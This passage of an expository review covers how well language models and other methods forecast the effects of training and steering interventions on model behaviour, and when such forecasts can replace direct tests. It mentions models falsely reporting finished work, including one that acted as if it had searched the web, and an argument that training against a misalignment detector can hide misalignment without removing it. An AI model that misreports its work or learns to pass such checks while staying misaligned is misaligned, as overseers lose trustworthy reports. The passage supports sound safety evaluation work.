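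The combined forecaster's probabilities are better than its ranking alone suggests. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged and 0 if not), is 0.134, compared with 0.173 for a constant forecast of 22%. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well when given the same four numbers (AUROC 0.785), but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast. This may be partly because the prompts included the rule for counting a failure but not the value of τ, whereas the regression was fitted to outcomes that depended on τ.

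When converted to yes-or-no predictions, the combined forecast was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. If it recognizes both equally well, a team that skipped the direct test after every "safe" forecast would skip about 61% of tests. About 11% of the skipped cases would be failures, half the 22% failure rate across all cases.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data, removing the 244 of 1,000 ordinary conversations that a classifier guided by the forecaster had flagged. In four models, training on the rest caused less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than training on everything. But most of these differences were tiny, and for GPT-4.1, removing 244 conversations at random worked better. An automated audit of longer conversations with GPT-4.1 found no clear benefit. A forecast that is useful for a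 whole dataset may therefore be poor at identifying which examples cause the problem, and forecasts of multiple-choice answers may be of little use for predicting behavior in open conversation.

### Forecasting research results

A team can also ask which of two interventions will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, studied this question for AI research in general. Each item in their test describes a goal and two methods from a published paper, and the right answer is the method that scored better on more of the paper's benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for older papers. On 1,585 pairs with at least one newer idea, it was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% before fine-tuning.

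The 52% is hard to interpret because the models saw each pair in both orders, and Wen and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if both answers were correct. Under this rule, guessing at random each time would score 25% on average, and guessing once and keeping the same choice for both orders would score 50%. The untuned models may therefore have had some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing.

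Groups of five experts judged 45 pairs on language-model topics that they knew. Their majority votes were right on 48.9% of the pairs, which is no evidence of skill. The fine-tuned system was right on 64.4%. Choosing the most accurate expert on each topic in hindsight would have given 60%. The system's advantage over the majority votes was only seven correct answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

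Published papers are an imperfect test because researchers usually publish methods that beat older ones. A model could score well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that their system was similarly accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, which suggests it did not rely on this shortcut. They also tested it on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out, and it was right 63.6% of the time.

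In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) got a similar result with a much smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards. Under the same strict scoring, it reached 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. However, the training pairs included other methods from the same leaderboards and years as the test pairs. On recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, the best fine-tuned versions scored between 46% and 49%. GPT-5 also fell to 46%, so these pairs were probably harder, but the small model had lost its advantage.

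Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, went further and had a language model predict the size of an improvement. They gathered 2,653 experiments from nine research projects, which together used about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. In each project, researchers had changed one starting setup in many ways, for example by altering the training data or the learning rate. Claude Opus 5 read a description of the setup and an untried change, then estimated how much the change would help. In one condition it also read results of earlier experiments from the same project, and in another it read results from different projects.

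The table compares forecasts made with and without earlier results. For the two studies of pairs, "with" means the researchers fine-tuned the model on earlier pairs.

| Forecast | Measure | Without earlier results | With earlier results | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two ideas, Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 52% | 77% | Experts: 49%, on 45 pairs |
| Better of two ideas, Mule and colleagues | Accuracy | 20–25% | 77% | GPT-5: 61% |
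| Effect of a change, results from the same project, Wang and colleagues | Spearman correlation | 0.51 | 0.77 | Linear regression: 0.60 |
| Effect of a change, results from other projects, Wang and colleagues | Spearman correlation | 0.63 | 0.73 | Nearest neighbors: 0.36 |

Under the same normality assumption as before, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 68% of pairs are ranked in the right order, and a correlation of 0.77 means that about 79% are. The last two rows cover different sets of projects, so their starting values differ.

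The comparison methods in Wang and colleagues' study received the same earlier results as the language model. One of them, nearest neighbors, copies the results of the most similar earlier changes. It worked fairly well within a project but badly across projects. In one case, it predicted that a variant of a training algorithm would help, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the new project already used that algorithm, and the variant made the results worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse the results would be, even without any earlier results, because it could take the starting setup into account.

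Better forecasts also led to better choices. Claude Opus 5 had to pick three of sixteen candidate changes to run, and it sometimes missed the best one. Giving it results from the same project reduced the improvement lost this way by 58%, and giving it results from other projects reduced it by 52%.

### Predicting what experts prefer

Language models do much worse at judging proposals for safety research. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test with 92 pairs of proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so even the best model may have had almost no skill. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026 and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two others scored near chance.

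General progress between August and November thus did not help. But a low score on this test does not necessarily mean a poor forecast, because the test compares answers with an expert's judgment rather than the result of an experiment. If a model disagrees with the experts, either could be wrong about which proposal would work.

On average, each of Wen and colleagues' experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but the majority was right only about half the time. That level of agreement is not much higher than chance would produce. Five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

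### When a language model's forecast is good

Access to earlier results improves forecasts the most, and using a stronger model does not make up for lacking them. Wang and colleagues gave 13 language models the same forecasting task from one project. The correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without earlier results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with results did better than the strongest without. Letting one model reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the results at the lowest reasoning effort raised it to 0.89.

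A forecaster needs past results that are detailed enough to learn from. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the abstracts of related papers, its accuracy on 600 pairs fell slightly, from 42.0% to 38.8%. Summaries of the whole papers raised it to 53.0%. The forecaster also needs enough background to learn from the results. Fine-tuning on the same pairs raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

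Asking a model for written reasoning does not reliably improve its forecasts. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own explanations, keeping only those that had led to correct answers, and accuracy fell slightly, to about 48%. Chen and colleagues saw almost no benefit from the same approach. If a model often reaches correct answers through bad reasoning, a model trained on its explanations will learn that reasoning. Chen and colleagues also note that their model rarely predicted failures, so few of its explanations for real failures were kept, and the training data underrepresented failures.

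Large differences are easier to forecast than small ones. Mule and colleagues' small model was right on 71% of pairs whose results differed by about one standard deviation and on about 85% of pairs that differed by more. Forecasts are therefore better suited to screening out clearly bad options than to choosing between two good ones.

Forecasting accuracy also depends on the form of the question. GPT-5.6 Sol often picked the right behavior from Ye and colleagues' list without seeing any earlier results, but leading models were close to chance when Chen and colleagues asked whether a failure would emerge. Each of Ye and colleagues' datasets is known to have an effect, so a forecaster only has to decide which of eight behaviors best fits the text. Chen and colleagues' forecaster has to know how strong an influence must be to change the model measurably, which the text of a dataset doesn't show.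 People who have seen many training runs could learn this threshold, and a regression can learn it too.

The flattery team has no training runs in which anyone measured false reports of finished work. It could show a language model how earlier datasets affected sycophancy, overconfidence and other behaviors, and ask it to infer the effect on false reports. The closest evidence that this might work is Wang and colleagues' forecasts across projects. Those forecasts transferred results between setups, but all five projects measured the same quantity, which was how well a model predicts text.

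## Measuring a forecaster's error on behaviors it has never seen

If the flattery team gets a forecast about false reports of finished work, it needs to know how often similar forecasts have been wrong. It can estimate that error rate only from forecasts about behaviors that were new to the forecaster, and even the largest studies contain just a few dozen such forecasts.

### Why more prompts don't help

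In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan and colleagues tested SteerBoost on 30 new concepts, with up to 9,450 answers per concept, or 283,500 in total. But if SteerBoost misjudges how emojis respond to steering, it will probably do so on most prompts. All the answers about emojis therefore count as one trial of whether it generalizes to a new concept, and the study has 30 such trials.

The standard error, the typical gap between a measured average and the true one, shows how much this matters:

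SE = √(σ_b² / K + σ_w² / (K × m))

K is the number of behaviors, and m is the number of answers for each. σ_b is how much the forecaster's accuracy varies between behaviors, and σ_w is how much single results vary within a behavior. Suppose accuracy averages 70% and σ_b is 15 percentage points. With K = 30 and m = 9,450, the standard error is 2.7 points, nearly all of it from variation between behaviors. Treating every answer as independent would give 0.09 points, which is about 30 times too small. Collecting ten times as many answers per behavior would leave the error at 2.7 points, but testing four times as many behaviors would halve it.

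The same applies to grids of effects. Liu and colleagues correlate forecasts with outcomes over 3,185 pairs of different values, but these pairs come from only 49 trained values. To estimate the uncertainty in their correlation of 0.45, a statistician would resample whole values rather than single pairs. Ong and colleagues use such a method, a cluster bootstrap, when they compare the propagation forecast with cosine.

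### Hiding one behavior at a time

With so few behaviors, setting aside a fixed group for testing is wasteful. Leave-one-behavior-out testing uses each of them in turn:

1. Remove every result that involves one behavior.
2. Fit the forecaster and choose all its settings on the remaining behaviors.
3. Forecast the hidden behavior and record the error.
4. Repeat this for every behavior and average the errors.

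Ong and colleagues never hide a source and a target at the same time. This makes little difference to the propagation forecast, which uses measured effects only to choose one setting. But it matters for nearest-neighbor transfer, because the team could predict a new vector's effect on false reports only if they knew how an earlier vector affected those reports.

Tests most easily go wrong at the second step. If researchers try many settings and keep the one that does best on the hidden behaviors, they partly select for luck. Fan and colleagues tried a simple probe at 28 combinations of token and layer, and the best combination changed with the model, the steering method and whether the concepts were new. If 28 settings were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard error of 2.7 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it is. Neighboring layers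 give similar scores, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

Fan and colleagues chose SteerBoost's settings using familiar concepts, so they did not tune it on the 30 new concepts used to test it. A developer who later keeps only SteerBoost's geometric features, because they did slightly better on the new concepts, has tuned on those concepts and needs fresh ones to measure the error.

Nested cross-validation avoids tuning the forecaster on the hidden behavior. Each time researchers hide a behavior, they repeat the hiding and testing on the remaining behaviors and pick the setting that performs best on them. Ong and colleagues chose the one setting of their propagation map this way.

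### What a perfect record can rule out

Suppose a forecaster has called n behaviors safe, and direct tests found it right every time. If its true failure rate is p and the behaviors are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The table gives the exact bound for several numbers of behaviors.

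| Behaviors without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 67 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The first four rows match the number of behaviors in the studies by Ye and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and Ong and colleagues. These rows show the strongest claims that studies of those sizes could support, but none of the four studies found a perfect forecaster. Even with no failures, a study of 30 behaviors can't rule out a failure rate of 9.5%, and a single failure raises the bound to about 15%. Researchers would need about 300 behaviors without a failure to lower the bound to 1%, and no study covered so far has that many.

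The calculation also assumes that the tested behaviors are a random sample of those the developer will face. Researchers choose behaviors they can elicit and grade, and Ong and colleagues' main results cover only targets with a dependable probe. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* examines this problem in a related method, which extrapolates from the worst scores in an evaluation set to the failure rate in deployment. That method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error, but it can predict too few when the evaluation set misses a rare kind of case that often fails.

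### Related behaviors count for fewer

If a forecaster is wrong about thoroughness, it is more likely to be wrong about depth of explanation too. When errors on any two behaviors have a correlation of c, n behaviors give roughly as much information about the average error as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With n = 30 and c = 0.1, that is 30/3.9, or about 8, and a perfect record would only rule out failure rates above roughly 32%. Adding behaviors of the same kind soon stops helping, because n_eff can never exceed 1/c, which is 10 in this example.

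Nobody has reported c for these forecasters. Ong and colleagues found that about five patterns account for most of their 67-behavior matrix, which suggests that c is not close to zero, although errors could be more independent than the effects themselves.

Many of the concepts in Fan and colleagues' list overlap, not just the two about bullet points. Of the 50 high-level concepts, 19 ask for an answer in some persona, such as a lawyer or a tutor, and 13 ask for one that mentions some topic. The held-out concepts were drawn at random, so nearly every held-out persona has a dozen or so others in the training set. SteerBoost's score on new concepts is therefore mostly evidence about new members of familiar families. Researchers could test an unfamiliar family by holding out all the personas at once, but each family would then count as a single trial. Ong and colleagues sort their behaviors into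 seven groups, so holding out one group at a time would give them seven trials.

### From a correlation to a decision error

Many of the published scores are Spearman correlations, and a team can't tell from one how often it would decide wrongly. If forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, a Spearman correlation ρ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of

r = 2 sin(πρ/6)

and the probability that a forecast and its outcome fall on the same side of their medians is

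P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with angles in radians. For Liu and colleagues' best representations, ρ = 0.45 gives r = 0.467 and P = 0.65. A team that used them to sort values into those that training strengthens more than usual and those that it strengthens less would be wrong about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 0.05 for written descriptions gives 52% correct. The same formula gives the chance of ranking two random cases in the right order, and the percentages for pairs in earlier sections come from it.

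A forecaster would need a correlation of about 0.95 to be right 90% of the time. Measurement noise can make that impossible. Even a perfect forecaster would appear to be right only 82 to 87% of the time at Ong and colleagues' noise limits for new sources.

The median is also a lenient threshold, because half of all cases fall on each side. A safety team cares more about the worst effects. Under the same assumptions, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.45 that flags the tenth of cases it predicts will be worst would catch about 30% of the true worst tenth. Real side effects may not follow a normal distribution, and if a few are extreme, the formula could be far off for those cases.

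### Calibration and declining to forecast

A forecaster that gives probabilities can at least show the team which forecasts are uncertain, provided that the probabilities are calibrated. About 20% of the behaviors given a 20% chance of failure should fail. This is hard to check with few behaviors. If researchers sort 30 forecasts into five equal groups by stated probability, each group has only six, and a true failure rate of 20% would often produce anywhere from zero to three failures in a group.

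A forecaster can also abstain when its confidence is low. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes to predict a language model's behavior from its activations on the prompt, before it wrote anything. On a separate set of examples, they looked for the lowest confidence level above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were correct. When confidence is below that level, the system runs the model and observes its behavior, which is equivalent to running the direct test.

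How often the probes made a confident prediction depended heavily on the behavior. When predicting whether the model would refuse to answer, they were confident on 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless requests, but on just over 15% in one set of partly unanswerable questions. They were right more than 90% of the time on both sets. When predicting whether the model would be unsure of its own answer, they were typically confident in only about 4% of cases.

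Ideally, a forecaster would decline to predict more often on unfamiliar material. Ashok and May also used probes to replace the model's written reasoning on classification tasks. When the probes were trained and calibrated on the same datasets they were tested on, this saved 65% of the computation on average and slightly raised accuracy. When they were trained and calibrated only on other datasets, it saved 81% but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. The second average covers fewer kinds of task, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the higher saving suggests that the probes answered more often on unfamiliar datasets. Those datasets still involved a familiar task, which is a milder change than a new behavior.

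### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a guarantee, whatever the forecaster and however the errors are distributed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, describe its simplest version. The team takes n cases that it did not use to fit the forecaster and sorts the sizes of the forecast errors. For a guarantee of 1 − α, the interval for a new case is

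forecast ± the k-th smallest error, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

If the team has 19 such behaviors and wants a 90% guarantee, then k = 18. Suppose the 18th smallest error is 12 percentage points and the forecast is that false reports will fall by 5 points. The interval then runs from a fall of 17 points to a rise of 7. A poor forecaster produces a wide interval, and because this one includes a rise in false reports, the team can't conclude that the intervention helps.

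The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. The new behavior's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 18 smallest. With fewer than nine behaviors, k is larger than n and the interval is infinite. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 behaviors.

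Having many prompts for each behavior does not get around this. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, extended conformal prediction to grouped data, such as students in schools. As Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, the method gives each of K measured groups a weight of 1/(K + 1), splits that weight among the group's observations, and assigns the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinitely large error. With 30 behaviors, the infinite error has a weight of 3.2%, so the method can't give a finite interval with a guarantee above 96.8%, even with a million prompts. An older method in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) builds an interval within each group and then combines them. For a guarantee of 1 − α, it needs at least 4/α − 1 groups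 to produce anything useful, which is 39 groups for 90% and 399 for 99%.

Mallick and colleagues developed a version that also uses a few observations from the new group. The flattery team could use it to combine a short test for false reports with its results on other behaviors. Mallick and colleagues tried it on simulated data and American income survey data, not on language models. It still assumes that the new group comes from the same population as the old ones.

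### When the new behavior is unlike the old ones

That assumption is the weak point for safety. The flattery team asks about false reports because they could do harm and because nobody has measured anything quite like them, not because it drew them at random from a list of behaviors. If a developer always asks for forecasts about the behaviors least like the measured ones, the error on each new behavior will tend to be among the largest, and the interval will miss more often than its stated rate.

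Barber and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee can be lost. They allow the team to give each past case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and show that

lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ measures how much the probabilities change if case i and the new case swap places. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the swap makes no difference and at most 1.

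Suppose ten of the team's 30 behaviors resemble false reports, with d = 0.02, and the other 20 do not, with d = 0.29. With equal weights, coverage can fall by as much as 6/31, or 19 points, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only 71% coverage. If the team gives the 20 dissimilar behaviors a weight of zero, coverage can fall by at most 0.2/11, or about 2 points. But the interval must then extend as far as the largest of the ten remaining errors, and with only eight behaviors it would be infinite.

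Barber and colleagues show the problem and the remedy on records of electricity use in Australia. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch, while intervals that gave recent data more weight stayed close to it. Time provides a natural order for the weights, because last week usually resembles this week more than last year does. Behaviors have no such order, and the weights have to be fixed without looking at the data, so the team would have to decide in advance which behaviors resemble false reports. That is much of what it wanted to learn from the forecast.

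The team also cannot simply measure the distances. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that nobody can guarantee coverage for an arbitrary new distribution, and that estimating total variation is impractical without knowing the probability densities. The paper proposes other ways to estimate the loss of coverage from unlabeled examples of the new cases. But a team with one new behavior has only one such example, because each behavior counts as a single case.

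Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only on average across behaviors. If fewer than a tenth of the behaviors are dangerous, a 90% interval could cover every change of style and miss every dangerous behavior. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (Luo, Wang and Tang, 2026) therefore defines a forecaster's error separately for each fine-tuning task before averaging it over tasks. It also separates the error that a forecaster could reduce by watching more of the training run from the error that would remain even after watching all of it. Declining to forecast reduces neither kind of error, but it keeps the team from relying on a forecast that nobody can improve.

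### Picking the best-looking intervention

A team that can forecast with little effort will forecast many candidates and pick the one with the best forecast. This selection adds its own error, since a candidate can rank first because it is good or because its forecast is too optimistic.

Suppose the team has 20 steering vectors. On average they reduce false reports by 5 percentage points, and their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 5. The forecast errors are unbiased, with a standard deviation of 10, which makes the correlation between forecasts and true effects about 0.45. The forecasts have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2. The highest of 20 normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast will be about 5 + 1.87 × 11.2, or 26 points. On average, only 5²/(5² + 10²), or a fifth, of the 21-point gap between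 that forecast and the mean reflects a larger true effect. The expected true reduction for that vector is therefore 5 + 21/5, or about 9 points.

So the choice is worth making, since 9 is better than 5, but the forecast for the winner is almost three times too high. The team can correct for this by shrinking every forecast towards the average by the same factor, but it can only learn that factor from behaviors that have both a forecast and a measured outcome.

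Ye and colleagues' search for datasets with side effects shows the effect of selection on real data. A cheap judge model picked out 9,119 datasets that seemed to cause the intended behavior. When a stronger judge not used in the search graded the same answers, only 72% of the datasets still qualified.

Using a forecast to choose among finished candidates is still much safer than training on it. Matt MacDermott makes this argument about tests for misalignment in a 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. In his example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass. If the developer trains models with randomly chosen ideas until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

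If the developer instead trains the model with a penalty for failing the test, the chance probably stays near 10%. MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close to a misaligned model that passes, so training can remove the signs of misalignment without removing the misalignment itself. Song and colleagues' experiment with J-Access, where training lowered the score while more facts returned, is consistent with this.

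MacDermott concedes that a weak test helps little. If 1% of models are aligned and these are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter added that ideas for alignment may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do, for an average of 10%, and that the test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will eventually get one even if no idea works, and it will be misaligned. If 20% of the ideas work, the probability that the passing model is aligned is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. The overall chance is therefore about 35%, compared with 50% if each idea independently had a 10% chance of working. Forecasts for similar steering vectors could share errors too, in which case trying more vectors would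 not help the team avoid them.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the division between training and validation is less sharp than MacDermott suggests, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. It says some of these measures are more useful for training and others for validation. There is a strong case for keeping a forecast out of training, because the error rates that researchers measured on other models no longer apply once a team has trained against it.

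### The main forecasters side by side

The table includes only behaviors whose results the researchers did not use to fit the forecaster. If they did not fit it to any measured effects, as with Liu and colleagues' persona vectors, the table includes all behaviors. The scores measure different things, so each is best compared with the baseline in its own row.

| Forecaster | Information used | New behaviors | Score | Baseline |
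|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerBoost, Fan and colleagues | First six tokens of a steered answer | 30 | Macro-F1 0.65–0.72 | 0.50–0.64, vector length and strength |
| Propagation, new source, Ong and colleagues | Unsteered, graded answers | 47–52 | Spearman 0.35–0.39 | 0.14–0.28, cosine |
| Propagation, new target, Ong and colleagues | Unsteered, graded answers | 37–46 | Spearman 0.27–0.37 | 0.14–0.23, cosine |
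| Nearest neighbor, new source, Ong and colleagues | Measured effects of other vectors | 47–52 | Spearman 0.47–0.52 | 0.15–0.26, average effect on the target |
| Damage from unlearning, Su and colleagues | Texts, 90 earlier runs | 10 topics | 58–89% of variance, best regression | 0%, constant forecast |
| Persona vectors, Liu and colleagues | Example answers, activations | 49 trained, 66 measured | Spearman about 0.45 | 0.05, descriptions |
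| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ye and colleagues | Training data, list of eight behaviors | 8 | 57% intended behavior named | 12.5%, guessing |
| Combined forecaster, Chen and colleagues | Training data, base rates from earlier runs | 0 | AUROC 0.80 | 0.71, base rate alone |

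## How accurate a forecast must be to replace a direct test

None of these forecasters is close to perfect, but a team doesn't always need a perfect one. The accuracy it needs depends on how much the test costs, how much harm a failure would do and how many failures the test would catch. If a test is expensive and a failure would do little harm, skipping the test can be sensible even when the forecast is often wrong.

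### A rule for skipping the test

Suppose a forecast predicts that the flattery team's vector will also reduce false reports of finished work. The team can deploy the vector now, or test it first and deploy it only if it passes. Four quantities matter:

- q is the false omission rate, the share of interventions forecast to be safe that in fact fail.
- L is the loss if the team deploys an intervention that fails.
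- s is the chance that a direct test would catch the failure.
- c is the cost of the test, including the cost of delay.

If the team skips the test, its expected loss is qL. If it tests, it pays c, and a share 1 − s of the failures still gets through, so the expected loss is c + q(1 − s)L. Skipping is better when

qL < c + q(1 − s)L, which simplifies to q < c / (sL)

The rule assumes that the team wants the lowest average loss, which is reasonable if it makes many such decisions and no single loss would ruin it. L must be finite, and if some failures are worse than others, L is the average loss from a failure. The rule also assumes that the team will drop any intervention that fails the test and has no other use for the result, such as improving later forecasts.

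The calculation also assumes that the team knows q for behaviors like this one, which is difficult with the few dozen behaviors in existing studies. And s must be the test's chance of catching failures that the forecast missed, which is lower than its usual detection rate if subtle failures tend to escape both.

So far the rule ignores false alarms, in which the test fails an intervention that works. If this happens to a share f of working interventions, and dropping one costs B in lost benefits, testing costs an extra (1 − q)fB on average. The limit becomes

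q < (c + fB) / (sL + fB)

This is higher than c/(sL) whenever that limit is below 1, so false alarms make it easier to justify skipping the test.

### A worked example

In this example with illustrative figures, 30 out of 100 interventions fail on the new behavior. The forecast correctly predicts 80% of the failures and 80% of the successes.

| | Forecast: fails | Forecast: works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
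| Fails | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Works | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 62 interventions that the forecast clears, 6 fail, so q is 6/62, or about 9.7%. Suppose a test costs $20,000 and catches 90% of failures.

If a failure costs $10 million, the limit is 20,000 / (0.9 × 10,000,000), or 0.22%. The forecast's error rate is more than 40 times that limit. Skipping the 62 tests would save $1.24 million but let through 5.4 failures that the tests would have caught, costing $54 million. To meet the limit while still clearing 80% of successes, the forecast would have to catch about 99.6% of failures. The team would also need a perfect record on about 1,350 independent behaviors to show with 95% confidence that q is within the limit.

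If a failure costs only $100,000, the limit is 22% and the team should skip the tests. Skipping them saves the same $1.24 million, and the extra failures cost $540,000. The forecast changes the decision here, because without it the team would have only the 30% base rate, which is above the limit, and would have to test everything.

At these test costs, a forecast with q = 9.7% justifies skipping the direct test whenever a failure costs less than about $230,000. For the combined forecaster of Chen and colleagues, where an estimated 11% of the cases it clears are failures, the threshold is about $200,000.

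### Acting on a forecast of failure

In the example, 14 of the 38 interventions forecast to fail (37%) would have worked. This error rate is much higher than the 9.7% for forecasts of success, but the team can act more safely on a forecast of failure. If it drops a vector that would have worked, it loses only the benefit B, and if it tests the vector first, it loses only the cost of the test. Acting on a wrong forecast of success can lose the team the full L.

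Doctors must similarly decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do neither. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A test is worthwhile only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment, and above the upper one, the doctor treats without further testing.

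For an intervention with a probability p of failing, the lower threshold is the limit already given, with p in place of q. To find the upper one, we compare dropping the intervention, which loses (1 − p)B on average, with testing it, which costs c + p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fB. Dropping is better when

p > ((1 − f)B − c) / ((1 − s)L + (1 − f)B)

The table adds two more illustrative figures to the example, a false-alarm rate f of 5% and a benefit B of $200,000.

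| Loss from a failure | Deploy untested if p is below | Drop untested if p is above | After a forecast of success (p = 9.7%) | After a forecast of failure (p = 63%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 30% | 85% | Deploy | Test |
| $1 million | 3.3% | 59% | Test | Drop |
| $10 million | 0.33% | 14% | Test | Drop |

A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to reject an intervention without a test but not to approve one. In the last row, the team should drop a vector with only a 15% chance of failure, because the test misses a tenth of failures and the vector would still be too risky if it passed.

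### Errors add up across behaviors

A team that deploys one vector usually relies on forecasts for many behaviors. If the forecast clears ten and each has an independent 9.7% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.097)¹⁰ = 0.64

To keep this chance below 5%, the team would need a q of about 0.5% for each behavior. Testing all ten with s = 0.9 would reduce the chance from 64% to about 9%.

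If errors on related behaviors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one failure is lower than 64%, but the average number of failures is still 0.97, and the team is more likely to face several at once.

If the losses from different failures add up, the team can apply the rule to each behavior separately. But if any failure would force it to withdraw the vector, at a single loss of L, the value of testing one behavior depends on which others it tests. If the team tests only one of the ten behaviors, there is a 60% chance that at least one of the other nine fails. The test then prevents the loss only 40% as often as it would if that behavior were the only one at risk. Testing a few behaviors can therefore be a poor use of money even when testing all ten is worthwhile.

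### Using forecasts to decide what to test

A team can use forecasts to decide how to spend a limited testing budget, rather than to skip tests altogether. The expected benefit of a test is psL, so the team should start with the behaviors where psL is largest relative to the test's cost. For example, a behavior with a 5% chance of a $10 million failure comes before one with a 60% chance of a $100,000 failure.

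If all failures are equally harmful, the team can test interventions in order of forecast risk, highest first. In the example, a team with enough money for 38 tests would catch about 22 failures this way, compared with about 10 by picking at random. This method requires only a ranking, not accurate probabilities, so it suits forecasters whose scores are far too low for approving interventions. Ong and colleagues' propagation forecast offers a similar improvement in finding the largest side effects when it flags a tenth of all side effects.

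The team can also run a short test before deciding on a full one. If the short test catches a share s₁ of failures and raises no false alarms, the chance that an intervention fails after passing it is

q′ = q(1 − s₁) / (1 − qs₁)

If the forecast probability of failure is 9.7% (q) and the short test catches 60% of failures (s₁ = 0.6), an intervention that passes the short test still has a 4.1% chance of failing. If a failure costs $500,000, skipping the full test is justified only when that chance is below 4.4%. The forecast alone would not justify skipping it, but the forecast and a passed short test together would. If the short test costs $2,000, the expected total cost is about $21,400, compared with $24,800 for going straight to the full test. The remaining failures are also ones the short test missed, so a full test of the same kind may catch fewer than 90% of them.

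The team should directly test a random sample of the interventions it would otherwise deploy untested. If it tests only those with a high forecast risk, it never finds out how often its forecasts of success are wrong, and q may rise as the model and the interventions change. These audits need many tests to be informative. With 60 random tests, q = 9.7% and s = 0.9, the team would expect to detect about five failures, a rate of 8.7% with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. It would then have to divide the observed rate by s to estimate q, because the tests miss some failures.

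OpenAI predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior, then measured the rates in real conversations after release (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The largest error was for a behavior close to a false report of finished work, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and learned only from these measurements that there were 35.2, about 21 times as many.

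### The case for skipping tests

The best argument for relying on forecasts is that full testing is impossible. Testing 20 candidate vectors on each of 67 behaviors takes 1,340 tests, which cost $26.8 million at $20,000 each, and users will still find behaviors that nobody listed. A team that insists on direct tests will in practice test a few behaviors and know nothing about the rest, for which even a weak forecast would be better than none.

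Testing many behaviors is easier if one test can cover several. Ong and colleagues had their judge grade every answer for all 67 behaviors, so adding a behavior required no new answers. This works for behaviors that show up in ordinary conversations, but testing for false reports of finished work requires prompts that give the model an unfinished task.

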